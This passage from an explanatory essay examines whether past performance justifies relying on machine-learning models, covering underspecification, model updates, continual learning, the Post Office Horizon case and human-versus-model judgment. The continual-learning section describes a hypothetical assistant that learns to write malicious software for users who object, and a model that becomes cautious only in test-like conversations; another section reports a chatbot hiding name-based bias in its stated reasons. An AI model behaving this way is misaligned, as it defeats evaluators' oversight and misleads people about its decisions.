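Two models can have the same test score for different reasons. Suppose radiographers at one hospital put a mark on the X-rays of their sickest patients. One model might learn to recognise pneumonia and another to recognise the mark, and both could score 90 per cent on that hospital's images. At a hospital that doesn't use the mark, the second model would do little better than guessing.

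D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the test but behave differently in use. The data do not determine which of these models the developer gets, so the result can depend on something as arbitrary as the random starting weights.

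The sepsis models built from Boston records show that models with similar scores can later perform very differently. The neural network with diagnosis codes started out slightly better than the one without them but ended up performing close to chance. The difference in inputs gave the developers a clue about what might go wrong, which they would not have with underspecified models, since those can have identical inputs.

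This weakens the argument from past performance in two ways. First, an ordinary test cannot show which of several equally good models will keep performing well, so developers also need tests that imitate the changes they expect, such as the removal of the codes or the marks. Second, a good record is evidence only about the particular set of weights that was used. A new model trained by the same method on the same data may match the old one's score but behave differently outside the test.

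### Freezing a model or updating it

When a model is frozen, its old tests remain valid for it, but the conditions it is used in keep changing. Updating the model to match current conditions means the old tests no longer cover it, and the new version may contain faults.

A hypothetical model handles 1,000 cases a month. It starts at 90 per cent accuracy and loses half a percentage point a month as conditions change. An update restores it to 90 per cent, but a faulty update lowers accuracy by 10 points for a month, until someone finds and repairs the fault. The table shows how many more errors the model makes in a year than one that stays at 90 per cent.

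| | From ageing | From faulty updates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen all year | 360 | 0 | 360 |
| Three updates, none faulty | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Three updates, one faulty | 90 | 100 | 190 |
| Three updates, all faulty | 90 | 300 | 390 |

In this example, updating is better unless every update fails. But if each fault lasted three months instead of one, a single faulty update would cause 300 errors, and freezing the model would be better. The choice therefore depends on how fast conditions change and how quickly the organisation finds faults. A model that uses stable physical measurements can stay fixed for longer than one that uses billing codes.

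Totals of this kind don't show negative flips, which are cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, or wider gaps between groups. Both can occur even when an update improves average accuracy.

An organisation can avoid some of the risk by running both versions on the same cases before or after switching, as Michigan's hospital did with its two sepsis models. Customers of a hosted model can stay on a fixed snapshot only until the provider retires it, and chatbot users usually cannot choose to stay on a version at all.

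### Systems that learn while in use

Systems that use continual learning have no fixed version to test, because their weights change while people use them. Stored memory, by contrast, leaves the weights unchanged, and a user can delete it.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates the problem with an imaginary coding assistant that learns whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before release, it refuses to write malicious software. Some users then object to refusals, most of them for a legitimate reason, such as testing their own company's security. If nine in ten have such a reason, a model that learns from user satisfaction will learn to give way when users object, including to the one in ten who has no legitimate reason. The original test of its refusals is then no longer accurate,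 even though nobody has attacked the system.

Continuously testing a model that keeps learning after deployment might not justify relying on it, because the model could learn from the tests and become more cautious only in conversations that resemble them. New learning could also overwrite the model's safety training, since the same weights hold both.

The essay's proposals include detailed logs of what the model learned, a separation between parts that learn and parts that stay fixed, and a limit on how far a model may move from its tested state before someone must retest it. The limit would be hard to set well. The comparison of Llama services showed that the distance between two sets of answers is a poor guide to the difference in their accuracy, so a simple limit on distance could block harmless changes and permit harmful ones.

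Another proposal is to check whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals are still intact, but methods for tracking them as a model learns do not yet exist. The scenario is a thought experiment, and in January 2026 frontier models did not yet use continual learning at scale. The essay also makes frozen models look safer than they are by treating a test as valid until the next version. The weights stay the same until then, but a new system prompt or a new kind of user can make the test out of date much sooner.

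### The legal presumption that computers work correctly

English criminal law includes an assumption similar to the argument for reliance. Courts presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, according to the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). Before 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 instead required proof that a computer had been working properly before a court could admit a statement from a document the computer had produced, according to a UK government press release.

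The Post Office's Horizon system shows what can go wrong, although it was ordinary accounting software that followed rules written by programmers, not a machine learning system. The Post Office introduced it in 1999 and prosecuted subpostmasters, who ran local branches, when it showed money missing from their accounts. More than 700 were convicted between 2000 and 2015, according to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*. The Post Office had argued for the change in the law that later spared it from having to prove that Horizon worked.

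The presumption's own contribution is less certain. The Post Office Scandal blog post *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says its author knows of no subpostmaster's case in which anyone quoted the presumption. It may have influenced cases mainly through what lawyers and judges took for granted. Subpostmasters also lacked the records they needed to show that Horizon was at fault, so proper disclosure by the Post Office might have prevented many convictions even under the same presumption.

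Even a good overall record would have been weak evidence in these cases, because prosecutors choose accounts that show missing money. Suppose an accounting system produces 100,000 branch accounts a year and gets 99.9 per cent of them right, while the other 100 wrongly show missing money. If theft causes a real shortfall at another 100 branches, half of the reported shortfalls are false.

With machine learning, it is also unclear what "operating correctly" means. An accounting program that adds up wrongly is malfunctioning, but a risk-scoring model can run as designed and still be wrong about one person in five. Partly for this reason, PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project that responded to the government's call for evidence, distinguishes rule-based systems from complex probabilistic ones. If a court knows only that a model was running properly, it still knows little about whether the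 model's output is true.

In March 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed abolishing the presumption (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Under her amendment, a court could admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew the amendment after discussions with the minister, who preferred to change the Criminal Procedure Rules. Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the subpostmasters, accepted that changing the rules might be the right approach but objected that it left the presumption in place.

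On May 1, the committee that writes those rules approved draft changes on hearsay and direct evidence from the same computer system, for ministers to discuss with the peers, according to the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026). However, the committee's next set of amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), most of which took effect on October 5, did not change the part on hearsay.

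The committee had warned of potentially severe consequences if courts required proof in every case that a computer had worked correctly. That is a reasonable concern, since so much evidence now comes from computers, but Chakrabarti's amendment would have avoided most of the burden by letting unchallenged evidence in without proof. Other countries manage with stricter rules. According to a letter from the minister that Arbuthnot described, France requires digital evidence to be shown to be reliable and unaltered, and Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols. In May 2026, the US Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules held back a proposed rule on machine-generated evidence for further study (*Report to the Standing Committee*, 2026).

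A right to challenge the evidence is of little use without the means to do so. Parallel Parliament records that, in the same debate, Baroness Kidron asked how anyone could contest a computer's output without proper access to the system that produced it. People who rely on a hosted language model face a similar difficulty, because the provider holds most of the evidence about whether the model has changed.

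### Comparison with human judgment

A system's flaws are not enough reason to reject it, because people also make mistakes, change their minds and treat groups unequally, and relying on them instead might be worse. In the Los Angeles policing trial, the racial make-up of arrests was no worse with the algorithm than with human analysts. Most of the chat models that researchers tested on job applications did not share human recruiters' preference for white candidates.

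Software is also easier to test in some respects. No recruiter would agree to read the thousands of paired applications that researchers gave each of those models, and one who did might notice the experiment and behave differently. But a person can answer questions about a decision, and a colleague can often tell when someone is tired or lacks the expertise for a task. The reasons that people and language models give for their own decisions are unreliable. Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, changed its decisions when the names on applications changed, but it did not mention race or gender.

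A fault in a widely used model can do more harm than one careless doctor because it can affect hundreds of hospitals at once. Patients can seek a second opinion from another doctor, but it is worth less if both doctors rely on the same model.

The choice is often between people alone and people using a model. Grote and colleagues point out that a doctor or judge usually has other evidence and an opinion of their own, so it matters how they combine these with the model's prediction. Suppose a doctor and a model each miss 20 of 100 ill patients. If their mistakes are independent, only about 4 patients go undetected, but if they miss the same patients, all 20 do. Using both also produces more false alarms. If each independently flags 10 per cent of healthy patients, together they flag 19 per cent.

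A model's accuracy is a poor measure of what it adds. The original sepsis model at Michigan rarely identified sepsis patients whom staff were not already treating in time. Human review can also add little, as when doctors reviewed the health-care algorithm's scores.

The most direct way to settle the question is a randomised trial that compares patients' outcomes with and without the model. Grote and colleagues consider such trials the ideal for medical models but warn that these trials raise methodological problems that drug trials do not. One difficulty is that a vendor may update the model or a hospital may change the alert threshold after the trial, whereas a drug's composition stays the same. The trial's result then applies to a system no longer in use.
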